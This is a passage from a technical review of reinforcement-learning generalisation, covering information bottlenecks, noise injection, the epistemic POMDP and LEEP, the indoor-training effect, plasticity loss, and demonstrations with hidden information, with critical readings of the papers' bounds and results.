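Part of the loss in return may come from having to learn the prior. Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, adapted the idea to sequences of actions, rewarding agents for actions that are easy to predict from earlier ones. One version learned to make the predictions, and the other used LZ4, a standard file compression program. In hopper, cheetah and walker tasks, the agent with the learned prior reached only about 75 per cent of the LZ4 agent's return, though it earned the most reward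 per bit in five of eight tasks. Saanum and colleagues think that a learned prior makes the bottleneck tighter because at first it can't predict even simple sequences, whereas LZ4 recognises repetition from the start.

### Missing observations, attacks and changed physics

Eysenbach and colleagues then tested whether agents that take in less information cope better with disturbances that were absent from training.

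"Robust Predictable Control" also tested agents with missing observations, deleting each observation with a fixed probability. When an observation is missing, RPC can use the code its model predicted. It was compared with the recurrent bottleneck and with ordinary agents that had a separately trained model of the environment. All the methods did about equally well on HalfCheetah and Walker with complete observations, but RPC kept more of its return when many were missing. RPC's information limit was 0.1 bits on HalfCheetah and 3 bits on Walker, so a suitable value again depended on the task.

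**Adversarial perturbations.** An adversarial perturbation is a small change chosen to do as much harm as possible. Perturbing the Ant robot's state in this way reduced a compressed agent's return less than an uncompressed agent's. The uncompressed agent was most vulnerable just before its feet left the ground, when its last actions determined its path through the air. When the observations were perturbed at every step, agents that used 3 bits or more ended up on their backs, while those with tighter limits stayed upright. This attack made only three small adjustments at each step, so a stronger one might also have defeated the agents that stayed upright.

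Compressed Ant agents also coped better than ordinary agents with a heavier body and a more slippery floor. The changes had to be larger than in earlier studies, because ordinary agents already tolerated small ones. An agent limited to 0.3 bits was more robust than one limited to 3 bits but performed worse under normal conditions.

You et al. found a smaller benefit. With the robots' mass halved, RPC kept 73.7 per cent of its normal score on average and SAC kept 69.7 per cent. Under the strongest observation noise, RPC kept 79.9 per cent and SAC 77.7 per cent. But RPC's normal scores were lower than SAC's, and its scores under noise could also be lower. With moderate observation noise, for example, RPC averaged 0.57 and SAC 0.72, on a scale where 1 is the best method's score without noise.

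The percentage of its return that an agent keeps can therefore be misleading. An agent that already performs poorly has less return to lose, just as a random agent has almost no generalisation gap. In the noise tests of Saanum and colleagues, the agents with the highest returns lost the largest share of them, but the agent that used LZ4 still had the highest average return at every noise level.

### What the guarantees are worth

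Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that a compressed agent can't lose too much by acting without observations. Suppose the agent runs open-loop, meaning that it acts only on the codes its model predicts. If $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible return, its expected return falls by at most

$$R_{\max}\sqrt{C/2}.$$

The formula requires $C$ in nats, although the constraint is stated in bits. With $C = 0.02$ nats for the whole episode, the permitted loss is $\sqrt{0.01}$, or 10 per cent of $R_{\max}$. With $C = 2$ nats, the permitted loss is 100 per cent of $R_{\max}$, so the bound is uninformative.

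The experiments were far outside the range where the bound is useful. According to the paper's appendix, a total of 2 nats at $\gamma = 0.99$ allows only 0.02 nats per step, which is about 0.03 bits. The limit of 0.3 bits per observation corresponds to about 21 nats per episode, and the bound then permits a loss of more than three times $R_{\max}$. Even at 0.1 bits, it permits a loss of nearly twice $R_{\max}$. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why RPC performed well with missing observations in the experiments.

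The proof also omits a factor of two when it converts a KL divergence into a difference between probabilities. The stated bound is still correct if returns can't be negative, but if they can range from $-R_{\max}$ to $R_{\max}$, the permitted loss doubles.

The other guarantee concerns new environments, and Eysenbach and colleagues present it as their main theoretical result in the published version of the paper. They treat a random environment as a mixture of deterministic ones, each specified by a random string of $b$ bits. Let $R^\pi(\hat{\mathcal M})$ be the policy's expected return in one of these and $R^\pi(\mathcal M)$ its expected return in the random environment. Then

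$$P\Big(\big|R^\pi(\hat{\mathcal M}) - R^\pi(\mathcal M)\big| > \varepsilon\Big) \le \frac{C+1}{2b\varepsilon^2 - 1}.$$

If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound for $b = 1{,}000$ is $11/19 \approx 0.58$, so a difference of more than 0.1 could occur more often than not. For $b = 10{,}000$, the bound falls to $11/199 \approx 0.055$.

The bound probably doesn't apply to overfitting, even though it looks much stronger in the second case. The appendix gives no proof, and the paper describes the result as a direct application of a 2018 theorem by Bassily and colleagues. That theorem concerns how much a learning algorithm's output reveals about its training examples, called $I(W;S)$ in the theory of supervised learning. RPC instead limits the information that a policy takes from its observations while acting. The paper's bound also replaces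 the number of examples in the original theorem with $b$, the length of the string that specifies an environment. The number of training levels therefore doesn't appear in the bound, and an agent trained on one level would get the same guarantee as an agent trained on 10,000.

### Why memorised levels cost so little

RPC's information limit may not discourage an agent from memorising levels. Brute, the program that replays a fixed sequence of moves in Atari games, uses no information from the screen, so it would satisfy even the strictest limit. A neural network trained on a single deterministic level could do the same by storing the whole route in its weights.

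With 200 training levels, the agent needs about 7.6 bits to identify which level it is in. After that, it can predict each code from the previous one, so the remaining observations add almost no bits. This averages 0.076 bits per observation over a 100-step episode, well within the limit of 0.3 bits used on Walker. An ordinary VIB with a fixed prior would penalise the agent for encoding the level's identity at every step. In this respect, compressing the whole sequence protects less against memorisation than compressing each observation separately.

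Eysenbach and colleagues didn't test this, since their robustness experiments disturb a task that the agent already knows. Their closest test of generalisation used a robot arm that had learned to push an object to varying positions. They searched for one or two of its codes that would solve a new task, such as pressing a button, opening a drawer or pushing the object around a wall. This was faster than training a SAC agent from scratch, although SAC eventually did better on the wall task. The codes were evidently useful beyond the original task, but this wasn't a zero-shot test because the search required practice on each new task.

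Other researchers have used similar penalties to train world models. In *JEDI*, Lim, Shah and colleagues (2026) interpret the error in predicting the next code as part of an information bottleneck, but they measure game scores rather than performance on unseen levels. In *RePo*, Zhu, Gadipudi and colleagues (2023) address incidental features more directly. Their codes have to predict rewards while carrying little information about the images beyond what the model can predict. A television in the background is hard to predict, so encoding it adds a penalty at every step. Their agents learned well despite such distractions. Unlike RPC, RePo has no information penalty in the policy's reward, so it doesn't encourage the agent to avoid the television.

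If the wallpaper never changes, however, the model can predict it perfectly after the first image, so the penalty does little to make the encoder discard it. Zhu and colleagues found that their encoder did not handle large changes in appearance, such as a new background. They had to adapt it using images from the new environment, but could leave the rest of the agent unchanged.

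## Repeated image guessing: when randomness is the right response to uncertainty

In the earlier cases, noise and bottlenecks removed harmful information or showed the agent more of each level. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) proposes another reason randomness might help. An agent in a new level may not know what to do even if it can see everything. If it can't remember what it has already tried, choosing partly at random may be its best option. The paper also proves that randomness can fail badly if it isn't based on what the agent is unsure about.

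### Guessing until right

The example uses FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. In each episode, the agent receives one picture and guesses its category. A correct guess ends the episode. After a wrong guess, the agent loses 1 point and guesses again, for up to 20 steps. The task differs from ordinary image classification only in allowing more than one guess.

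Ghosh and colleagues trained a DQN agent, which always takes the action with the highest estimated value, on 10,000 pictures. They gave it the outcome of every possible guess for every training picture, so it couldn't fail for lack of exploration. On test pictures, it either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong guess until time ran out. The picture doesn't change after a wrong guess, so the action with the highest estimated value stays the same.

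All three agents did equally well in training, but two variants did better on test pictures. One guessed at random after a wrong first guess. The other used elimination, trying the labels in order of probability without repeating any. Suppose the first guess is right for 90 per cent of test pictures. An agent that keeps repeating it loses an average of 2 points per picture, because it loses 20 points on each of the other 10 per cent. An agent that guesses at random after the first mistake loses about 0.9 points on average. Elimination loses no more than that, because it makes at most nine wrong guesses per picture, and it loses much less if the second guess is usually right.

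### The epistemic POMDP

A Markov decision process (MDP) is an environment whose current state contains everything relevant to the agent's next decision. Every MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic and needs no memory. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent can't see the whole state.

The guessing task is an MDP, because the picture determines its label. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be a complete environment, here a rule that assigns a label to every possible picture. Many such rules fit the training data $\mathcal{D}$ but disagree about new pictures, so the data don't determine every new picture's label. The distribution $P(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D})$ describes how plausible each rule is, given the data and the agent's prior assumptions.

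Ghosh and colleagues define the epistemic POMDP as follows. At the start of each episode, chance selects one environment from $P(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D})$. The agent acts in that environment until the episode ends, without being told which one it is. A policy's return in this POMDP is

$$J_{\text{po}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim P(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D})}\big[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\big],$$

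where $J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)$ is its return in environment $\mathcal{M}$. If the prior assumptions are correct, this is exactly the return to expect on test levels. "Epistemic" means that the hidden part is a gap in the agent's knowledge. Rahme (2022), in *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms*, stresses that the level itself stays visible. What the agent can't see is how the level will respond to its actions.

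A wrong guess rules out every environment in which that guess would have been right, so the best policy usually needs memory, even though the original task doesn't. An agent without memory has to use the same probabilities every time it receives the same picture. If it always gives one answer and that answer is wrong, it will repeat the mistake every time, so the best memoryless policy is usually random.

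Standard training doesn't teach either behaviour. Ghosh and colleagues illustrate this with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map. In the training zoos, it can learn to read every map perfectly, so training teaches it to use the map. But if it misreads more than 5 per cent of the maps in new zoos, looking through the windows would work better.

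### A worked example

Suppose a new picture is a shirt with probability 0.9 and a coat with probability 0.1, given the training data. If the policy guesses label $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, and $i$ is correct, it makes an average of $1/\pi_i - 1$ wrong guesses first. Averaged over the labels, whose probabilities are $p_i$, the cost is

$$\sum_i \frac{p_i}{\pi_i} - 1.$$

The expected number of guesses is lowest when $p_i/\pi_i^2$ is the same for every label, so the best $\pi_i$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p_i}$. Here the square roots are in the ratio 3 to 1.

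| Strategy | Probability of guessing shirt, coat | Average wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Always the likelier label | 1, 0 | Never finishes in 10% of episodes |
| Uniformly at random | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.0 |
| In proportion to probability | 0.9, 0.1 | 1.0 |
| In proportion to the square root | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.6 |
| Elimination, which needs memory | Shirt first, then coat | 0.1 |

Guessing in proportion to the probabilities is no better than tossing a coin, because the policy seldom guesses "coat" and so takes a long time when "coat" is correct. A policy that rules out each wrong guess makes a sixth as many mistakes as the best memoryless policy.

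The square-root rule assumes that later mistakes count as much as early ones. For a discount factor $\gamma$, Ghosh and colleagues' more general formula for the return implies that the best memoryless policy always guesses the shirt when $\gamma$ is at most 2/3. Above that, the best policy guesses the shirt with probability $(2+\gamma)/(4\gamma)$, which falls to 0.75 as $\gamma$ approaches 1. At $\gamma = 0$ only the first guess matters, as in supervised learning, so a classifier has no reason to guess at random.

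### Could noise and bottlenecks work this way?

Ghosh and colleagues suggest this may help explain why several regularisers work. Noise in the state, random actions encouraged by an entropy bonus, and information bottlenecks all introduce some partial observability during training. For bottlenecks, they cite Igl and colleagues and Lu and colleagues.

The guessing task shows how this could happen. Suppose that noise makes a training picture of a shirt hard to distinguish from one of a coat. A memoryless agent that receives the noisy picture does best in training by giving each label some probability. If a new picture looks like a mixture of the two, the agent will probably also vary its guesses instead of repeating one.

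However, noise makes the agent unsure which picture it has received, whereas during testing it is unsure how to label a picture it sees clearly. These two kinds of uncertainty match only if the noise blurs together situations that the training data also leave unresolved. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of partial observability need not be equivalent. None of their experiments used input noise or a bottleneck, so the explanation is a conjecture.

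They use a 2019 result by Eysenbach and Levine to give one case in which an entropy bonus produces exactly the right amount of randomness. If an agent makes a single choice, action $k$ earns reward $r_k$, and the entropy bonus has weight 1, the best policy chooses $k$ with probability proportional to $e^{r_k}$. By the square-root rule, the same policy is optimal in the guessing task if the probability that $k$ is correct is proportional to $e^{2r_k}$. For the shirt and coat, the two rewards would have to differ by $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. There is no reason to expect ordinary training rewards to match the agent's uncertainty in this way.

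### When randomness everywhere fails

To show that generic randomness can fail, Ghosh and colleagues built a decision tree. The agent starts at the top and goes left or right at each of $n$ steps. The reward is equally likely to be at the far left or far right of the bottom row. If the agent ends up anywhere else, it returns to the top and tries again. It can see where it is in the tree but doesn't remember earlier attempts.

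The best memoryless policy chooses at random at the top of the tree, then always goes left in the left half and right in the right half. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2. An agent that always goes left succeeds immediately in one environment and never in the other.

Now suppose that the agent can't commit, because in every state each action has a probability of at least $\beta$. An attempt then succeeds with a probability of at most

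$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\beta)^{n-1}.$$

As the tree gets deeper, this agent's advantage over completely random choice shrinks to a negligible fraction of the best policy's advantage. It acts randomly at the top of the tree, where randomness helps, but also lower down, where the right move is clear.

The proof holds the discount factor fixed while the tree grows. In that limit, always going left does almost as well as the best memoryless policy, because the delay before a second attempt makes its reward nearly worthless. The proof's formulas also cover cases in which both extremes fail. With a discount factor of 0.9999 and $\beta = 0.1$, the expected returns are:

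| Policy | 20 steps deep | 100 steps deep |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Random at the top, then committed | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Random at the top, then 10% errors | 0.97 | 0.0015 |

In the shallow tree, generic randomness is almost as good as the ideal policy and far better than none. In the deep tree it is disastrous, because a single error ruins an attempt. The depth of the tree represents the number of moves the agent has to get right in a row. Random actions could help in CoinRun perhaps because a character there can often recover from a stray move. The theorem shows that bad cases exist but does not show that they are common.

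The theorem also doesn't apply equally to every regulariser. Replacing 10 per cent of actions with random ones guarantees some randomness in every state. An entropy bonus doesn't, because the agent can give up the bonus where a mistake would lose a lot of reward. A VIB doesn't either, because its encoder can transmit some observations almost without noise. But the encoder isn't trained to add more noise to unfamiliar observations.

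Sometimes the right response to uncertainty is caution. In another of Ghosh and colleagues' examples, each of two actions earns 1 point in one environment and loses 2 in the other, and a third action earns nothing. If the environments are equally likely, choosing at random between the first two loses an average of 0.5 points per step. The best memoryless policy always takes the third action, even though it isn't the best action in either environment.

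### LEEP: randomness where policies disagree

Ghosh and colleagues' method, linked ensembles for the epistemic POMDP (LEEP), tries to make the agent random only where it is uncertain. It trains four PPO policies, each on its own set of levels sampled with replacement from the training levels, so some levels appear more than once in a set and others not at all. With 200 training levels, each policy sees about 127 different ones on average. The four sets stand in for four environments drawn from $P(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D})$.

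To combine the policies, LEEP takes the highest probability that any of them gives to each action and rescales the results to sum to 1:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\max_i \pi_i(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \max_i \pi_i(a' \mid s)}.$$

If all four policies give going left probability 1, so does the combined policy. If three give left probability 1 and one gives right probability 1, the combined policy chooses each with probability 1/2. Training also penalises each policy in proportion to $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \pi)$, which discourages it from straying far from the combined policy. A similar scheme provably finds the best memoryless policy for the sampled environments, but LEEP uses a different form of the penalty and a weight chosen by experiment, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

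Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on four Procgen games in which earlier agents had overfitted badly, with five runs per game. Rahme gives the scores on unseen levels after 25 million steps:

| Method | Maze | Heist | BigFish | Dodgeball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.11 | 2.84 | 3.89 | 1.68 |
| PPO with a memory of the episode | 5.25 | 2.83 | 2.74 | 1.57 |
| LEEP | 6.53 | 3.73 | 4.16 | 1.69 |

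LEEP was clearly better in Maze and probably better in Heist. The difference in BigFish is small compared with the variation between PPO runs. Ghosh and colleagues also report a significant improvement in Dodgeball, but there is none in these scores.

Some of LEEP's improvement on Heist could come simply from acting more randomly, since Keshari's uniformly random policy did better on unseen Heist levels than PPO did here.

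The agent with a memory used a recurrent network that had learned to identify the current training level from the episode so far, with more than 99 per cent accuracy. The agent still did no better than PPO on new levels. An agent needs memory to eliminate wrong guesses, but an agent that can solve every training level without mistakes gains no reward from learning to recover from them.

When Ghosh and colleagues reduced the number of Maze levels to 50, PPO's return on unseen levels fell during training until it was lower than that of the random policy it started with. LEEP avoided this decline.

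Further tests suggest that LEEP needs both the ensemble and the penalty. Its score in Maze rose from 5.11 with one policy to 5.85 with two, 6.53 with four and 6.91 with eight. With four policies but no penalty, it was 5.78. Averaging the policies' probabilities instead of taking the highest also gave worse results on unseen levels. The guessing task doesn't explain this last result. If three of the four policies favour one label, and that label is correct with probability 0.75, both ways of combining them lead to one wrong guess on average.

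### Later tests and rival explanations

Zisselman and colleagues ran LEEP on all sixteen Procgen games. It beat PPO on unseen levels in Maze, Heist and BigFish and did worse in the other thirteen, often by a wide margin. In StarPilot, it scored 3.2 and PPO scored 24.9. LEEP's training scores in such games were also very low, so it had failed to learn even the training levels. Part of the reason may be that its four policies shared the amount of experience PPO would have used for one, but doubling the training time in Miner didn't help.

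On unseen Maze levels, an ensemble that took random actions whenever its members disagreed scored 6.2, compared with 5.6 for PPO and 8.2 for ExpGen, which switches to its explorer instead. This supports the idea that an agent should behave differently when it is uncertain, but random actions achieved less than a quarter of ExpGen's improvement over PPO. Exploring a maze systematically is more like eliminating options than repeatedly guessing at random.

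The right amount of agreement depended on the game. In Heist, Zisselman and colleagues required eight of ExpGen's ten reward-seeking policies to agree. In five games, including StarPilot and CoinRun, they required only one, which effectively turns exploration off. They also warn that exploring is dangerous when one wrong action could be disastrous.

Jiang and colleagues put more weight on exploration during training. Too little exploration can't explain the failure in the guessing task, because the agent already had the outcome of every guess for every training picture. But most agents don't have such complete data, and both problems may affect them. Randomness during the test can also matter in itself. Keshari's agents in Miner failed on unseen levels when they always took the most probable action.

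Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Markovian*, applied the argument to language models that learn to solve mathematics problems. They first trained a small network to find a hidden target by writing the same digit three times. The target was 000 or 111 in training and 222 in the test. With standard training, the network memorised the two training answers and failed the test. With their method, BARL, which rewards the network for trying plausible answers it hasn't ruled out, the network generalised well. However, in the version that worked best, the list of plausible answers was 000, 111 and 222, so training had already rewarded the network for trying the test answer.

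BARL's average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems was 0.4 to 1.9 percentage points higher than that of GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method for language models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also used GRPO to train a model with responses limited to 32 tokens (short pieces of text). The model learned to skip the reasoning and state only the answer. It eventually matched the training accuracy of a model allowed 1,024 tokens but did poorly on new problems. High training accuracy therefore didn't require learning to check or revise an answer.

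Language-model agents also repeat failed actions, as the DQN agent repeated its wrong guesses. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) compares two agents on household tasks in a text-based simulator. For the agent with standard training, 19 of 37 invalid actions were exact repeats of one that had already failed, compared with 10 of 41 for the agent trained to explore. In scenes neither agent had seen in training, the exploring agent's lead in success rate roughly doubled, to about 12 percentage points, and when it failed, it kept exploring instead of looping. The counts are small, and the comparison doesn't separate uncertainty about new scenes from other benefits of exploration.

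## Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout: agents trained without noise that do better under noise

Noise can make a task harder to learn, and this can outweigh the benefit of training with it. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) tested agents in noisy versions of simple video games. Agents trained in the original game often scored higher than agents trained in the noisy one. Bono and colleagues named the effect after a tennis player who prepares for a windy outdoor match by practising indoors. In some simulated control tasks, noisy observations can stop an agent from learning at all.

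### Sixty small games

Bono and colleagues rewrote Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout as small grid games, so that their program could list every possible state. For each state and action, the rules of the game give a probability $p_j$ of moving to state $j$. The noisy version replaces it with

$$p'_j = \frac{|S|\,p_j + \delta_j}{|S| + \sum_k \delta_k},$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states and each $\delta_j$ is a random draw from a Gaussian with mean 0. Its standard deviation is 0.1 at the low noise level and 0.5 at the high level. The program draws new values before every game.

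The noise allows jumps that the normal rules forbid. For example, Pac-Man and a ghost might both land in distant corners after a single step. The formula can produce negative probabilities, and the paper doesn't explain how the program handles them. If the program sets them to zero, the chance of a forbidden jump is about 4 per cent per step at the low noise level and 17 per cent at the high one.

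The 60 variants consist of 33 of Pac-Man, 18 of Pong and 9 of Breakout. They differ in the grid, the noise level and the opponent's behaviour. A ghost may move at random, follow Pac-Man with probability 0.3 or 0.6, or sometimes teleport, and the computer's paddle in Pong may move at random or follow the ball. The added noise is present in 36 variants, while 18 are noise-free and 6 have teleporting ghosts.

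Most of the agents were tabular, meaning they stored a separate value for each action in each state instead of using a neural network. They learned with Q-learning or SARSA, which both move the stored value towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next action. Q-learning uses the best next action, while SARSA uses the one the agent actually takes. Each agent trained for 1,000 episodes and played ten test games after every ten training episodes. Bono and colleagues averaged the scores of 500 agents.

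### Where noise-free training won

| Test game | Learning method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, hardest grid, random ghost | Q-learning and SARSA, each with two ways of exploring | Noise-free training won at both noise levels |
| Pac-Man, three grids, following ghost | SARSA | Noise-free training won at both noise levels |
| Pong and Breakout, two grids each | SARSA | Noise-free training tied or won at both noise levels |
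| Pac-Man, two grids, teleporting ghost | SARSA | Training with an ordinary random ghost won |

Bono and colleagues also found the effect in Pong when the paddle behaved differently in training and testing, though by a smaller margin. They plotted the scores as curves without printing the numbers, so the exact margins are unknown. They also didn't count the variants in which noise-free training did better. The differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001), but with 500 agents per curve, even a small difference can be significant.

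Training without noise wasn't always better. For instance, agents trained with noise did better on the easiest Pac-Man grid with a random ghost.

### Which states the agents visited

To explain the exceptions, Bono and colleagues recorded every combination of state and action that each agent tried in training, then calculated the share that only one of the two agents had tried. This share was negligible in a Pac-Man game where training without noise did better. In the game on the easiest grid, where it did worse, the agents trained with noise had tried many combinations that the agents trained without noise had not.

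The same pattern held on average across the Pac-Man and Pong variants. The rank correlation between the share and the noise-trained agents' lead was 0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong, so differences in exploration explain only part of the outcome. The 2025 paper defines the lead the other way round, which would reverse the finding. This is probably a mistake, because *Look Around!* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, uses the definition that fits the other results.

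In an interview with MIT News, Serena Bono compared the losing cases to a tennis player who practises only the forehand indoors and then needs a backhand outdoors. A tabular agent's stored values still apply in any state it has visited, even if a random jump took it there, but they give it no basis for choosing an action in a new state. Brute, which replays a fixed sequence of moves, would fail after the first jump.

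This explains why noise-free training often does the agent little harm, but not why it gives an advantage. Part of the answer may be that this kind of noise changes the best strategy very little. Averaged over many games, a random jump is equally likely to end in any state, whichever action the agent chose. The jumps don't favour any action, and mainly make distant rewards less certain. In a game that never ended, they would affect the best strategy in the same way as a lower discount factor. The agents used a discount factor of 0.9, which the noise would reduce to about 0.87 or 0.75.

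The jumps make the values harder to learn. The agents had a fixed learning rate of 0.05, so each new experience moved a stored value 5 per cent of the way towards the latest result. If a jump occurs 17 per cent of the time and changes that result by 100 points, the stored value keeps fluctuating, with a standard deviation of about 6 points. An unnecessary step in Pac-Man loses only 1 point, so a fluctuation of this size can easily make a worse move look better.

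Q-learning provably finds the optimal values even in a noisy game, given unlimited experience and a learning rate that shrinks at a suitable pace. The indoor-training effect therefore depends on how the agents trained, and more training or different settings might reduce it.

### How far the effect reaches

Bono and colleagues also tested DQN, which uses a neural network, on the three Pac-Man grids. They trained 50 agents for 10,000 episodes each and report results consistent with those of the tabular agents, though the games were still tiny. They list deep reinforcement learning and real-world environments as open questions.

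The agents also trained and tested on the same grid. The experiments therefore measure the harm noise does in a familiar level, but not whether it would help in a new one. On CoinRun, random actions slowed learning but improved performance on unseen levels. Noise is worthwhile as a regulariser only if that improvement outweighs the harm to learning.

### Noisy sensors on a cart and pole

Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) ran a similar comparison on a version of CartPole in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*. They added random noise to the agent's readings of position and speed, to the force on the cart, or as a tapping force on the top of the pole. Agents trained without noise coped well with moderate noise in their readings or actions, but less well with taps on the pole.

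They then trained PPO and RAP, a method that trains an agent against a group of adversaries, with various amounts of noise for a million steps. The effect depended on where the noise entered:

- **Observations.** The return dropped to nearly zero as soon as training included any noise, whatever the noise level in the test.
- **Actions.** Training noise made little difference until it reached certain high levels, where the return collapsed.
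- **Taps on the pole.** The return fell gradually as training noise increased. Agents trained with strong taps did slightly better than others when the test also had strong taps, but still far worse than an agent in calm conditions.

When Glossop and colleagues trained PPO with taps for longer, up to two million steps, its results got worse. They suggest that the network may have been unable to learn the behaviour of both the cart-pole and the noise, but each random value was independent of the last, so the noise had no pattern to learn. The reward may have contributed to the collapse under noisy observations, because it is close to zero unless the pole is nearly upright and the cart nearly centred. An agent that never gets near that state has little to learn from.

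Other kinds of variety in training did help. In a supplementary experiment, Glossop and colleagues trained PPO on cart-poles with randomly varied lengths and masses. The table gives PPO's average error (lower is better).

| Test | Trained on one cart-pole | Trained on widely varied cart-poles |
|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Length and masses 1.5 times normal | 17.3 | 0.18 |
| Noisy observations and actions | 2.5 | 0.35 |
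| Taps on the pole | 20.6 | 1.5 |

Neither agent trained with noise, but the one trained on many different cart-poles performed better under it. Varying the physics exposes an agent to new situations while leaving its readings exact. This doesn't always help. On a harder task, in which a simulated drone had to follow a circular path, PPO with varied physics never learned to track the path accurately.

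### Simulated robots and loss of plasticity

In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained SAC, an actor-critic method that learns from stored data, on three simulated robots. Training lasted a million steps, with Gaussian noise added to SAC's observations or actions. Mild observation noise strongly impaired SAC on the two harder tasks, quadruped-run and humanoid-walk. Action noise noticeably reduced performance only at higher levels. The two noise scales aren't directly comparable, because a robot's body partly absorbs a disturbance to its motors before it affects the next observation.

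Bordne and Biedenkapp write that this confirms the earlier finding that noise does more harm in training than in testing. Their results are consistent with that finding, but they report no scores for agents that trained without noise and were then tested with it, so they didn't repeat the comparison.

Their main subject was plasticity, a neural network's ability to keep learning. To measure it, they copied the critic at various points in training and trained each copy to match its own initial outputs plus random offsets. Their measure of plasticity was the fraction of the initial error that the copy could remove in a fixed number of updates.

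On quadruped-run, more noise led to more runs with low plasticity, and most of the runs that learned nothing had lost nearly all their plasticity. The loss was greatest early in training. On walker-run, the easiest task, noise instead left the networks more plastic. Bordne and Biedenkapp suggest that mild noise kept the agent from settling too early on a simple behaviour. Walker-run agents with more plasticity didn't score higher, though, so preserving plasticity isn't always useful.

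They also tried replacing the networks with freshly initialised ones every 200,000 steps while keeping the stored data. These resets improved the results on the two harder tasks, and their advantage grew with the level of observation noise. Some of that growth may come from the scoring, which divides each method's lead over a random agent by the best method's lead. A 100-point advantage counts as 0.2 when the best method beats the random agent by 500 points, but as 0.5 when that lead is only 200. Resets also helped with action noise, but their advantage didn't grow with the noise level.

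### Four possible causes

These studies suggest four ways in which noise could disrupt learning, and each has different implications for when to add it.

| Possible cause | Where it applies | Implication for timing |
|---|---|---|
| Harder credit assignment: the agent can't easily tell which action led to a good result | All noise that affects results | Add noise late, or collect more data |
| Loss of the Markov property: an observation no longer contains everything relevant to the next decision | Observation noise | Timing matters little, but the agent needs a memory |
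| Noisier value targets: the critic learns from unreliable estimates | Methods that learn from their own estimates | Wait until the critic is stable |
| Loss of plasticity: the network becomes less able to learn | Neural networks | Avoid noise early, or reset the network afterwards |

**Credit assignment** is the most likely cause in the tabular games, where forbidden jumps disturb the results of good and bad moves alike. If noise doubles the standard deviation of the return, an agent needs four times as many episodes to judge an action equally well. Robots may be especially vulnerable, since *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Young and Pugeault, 2024) found that trained control policies can be chaotic, so one small disturbance can greatly change the states and rewards that follow. More data should make credit assignment easier, but extra training didn't help PPO with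 taps on the pole.

**Loss of the Markov property** lowers the best score an agent can reach, especially without a memory, because the agent can't tell the robot's true position from a single noisy reading. But this can't explain on its own why an agent trained with noise does worse than one trained without it when both face the same noisy test. The agent trained with noise could use any policy the other agent learns, if it could find it. Bordne and Biedenkapp also saw similar declines in plasticity with strong action noise, which leaves the observations exact.

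**Noisier value targets** probably caused the worst failures. On quadruped-run with the strongest observation noise, ordinary SAC's value estimates grew out of control and training never recovered. This didn't happen on humanoid-walk, where resets also made less difference. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that keeping the estimates stable matters more than preventing overfitting to early, noisy data. They also cite a 2024 Atari study by Farebrother and colleagues, in which training the critic to predict categories of return worked better than ordinary regression, but only when the games had action noise. Selective noise injection similarly protects the critic from noise inside the network.

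Loss of plasticity can't explain the results of tabular agents, which have no network that could lose its ability to learn. In neural networks, resets help and plasticity is lost early, which both suggest that noise does the most lasting harm at the start of training. The image classifiers of Igl, Farquhar and colleagues also support this, since they never fully recovered from altered data early in training. But the walker-run results show that early noise can also preserve plasticity when the task is easy.

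Three of the four causes are reasons to start training without noise and add it later. *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* (Glossop, 2022) proposed this as future work, along with alternating between noisy and noise-free training. Bono and colleagues' exploration results suggest a limit to the delay. If noise leads the agent to states it would otherwise never see, the noise has to start early enough for the agent to learn what to do there. None of these experiments varied the timing of the noise, although *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) reports that language-model agents do better when their training noise follows a schedule.

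## Robot manipulation: hiding information from the demonstrator or the policy

Many robot manipulation policies learn by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task many times, and a network is trained to reproduce the recorded action for each recorded observation. This method, called behavioural cloning, is supervised learning on a fixed dataset. It has no rollout policy or critic, so noise can't degrade the data or the value estimates. Imitation therefore tests the effect of hiding information more directly than reinforcement learning does, although a robot's mistakes still change what it observes during the test.

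Researchers have hidden information either from the person giving the demonstrations or from the policy that learns from them. Hiding it from the demonstrator worked well on new tasks. Hiding it from the policy sometimes helped and sometimes ruined the policy, depending largely on whether the policy needed the hidden information.

### Demonstrators who can't see the hole

*Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* describes a robot arm that has to push pegs of ten shapes into matching holes. The arm starts 10 cm above the hole, holding the peg, turned by up to 60 degrees either way. A person operates it while watching video from two wrist cameras. In half of the demonstrations, software covers the hole in the live video, so the operators cannot see which way to turn the peg and have to search for the right angle.

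The recordings kept the uncovered video, so both sets of policies trained on complete images and only the demonstrated behaviour differed. The blindfolded operators averaged about 149 steps across the five training shapes, compared with 72 for the sighted ones.

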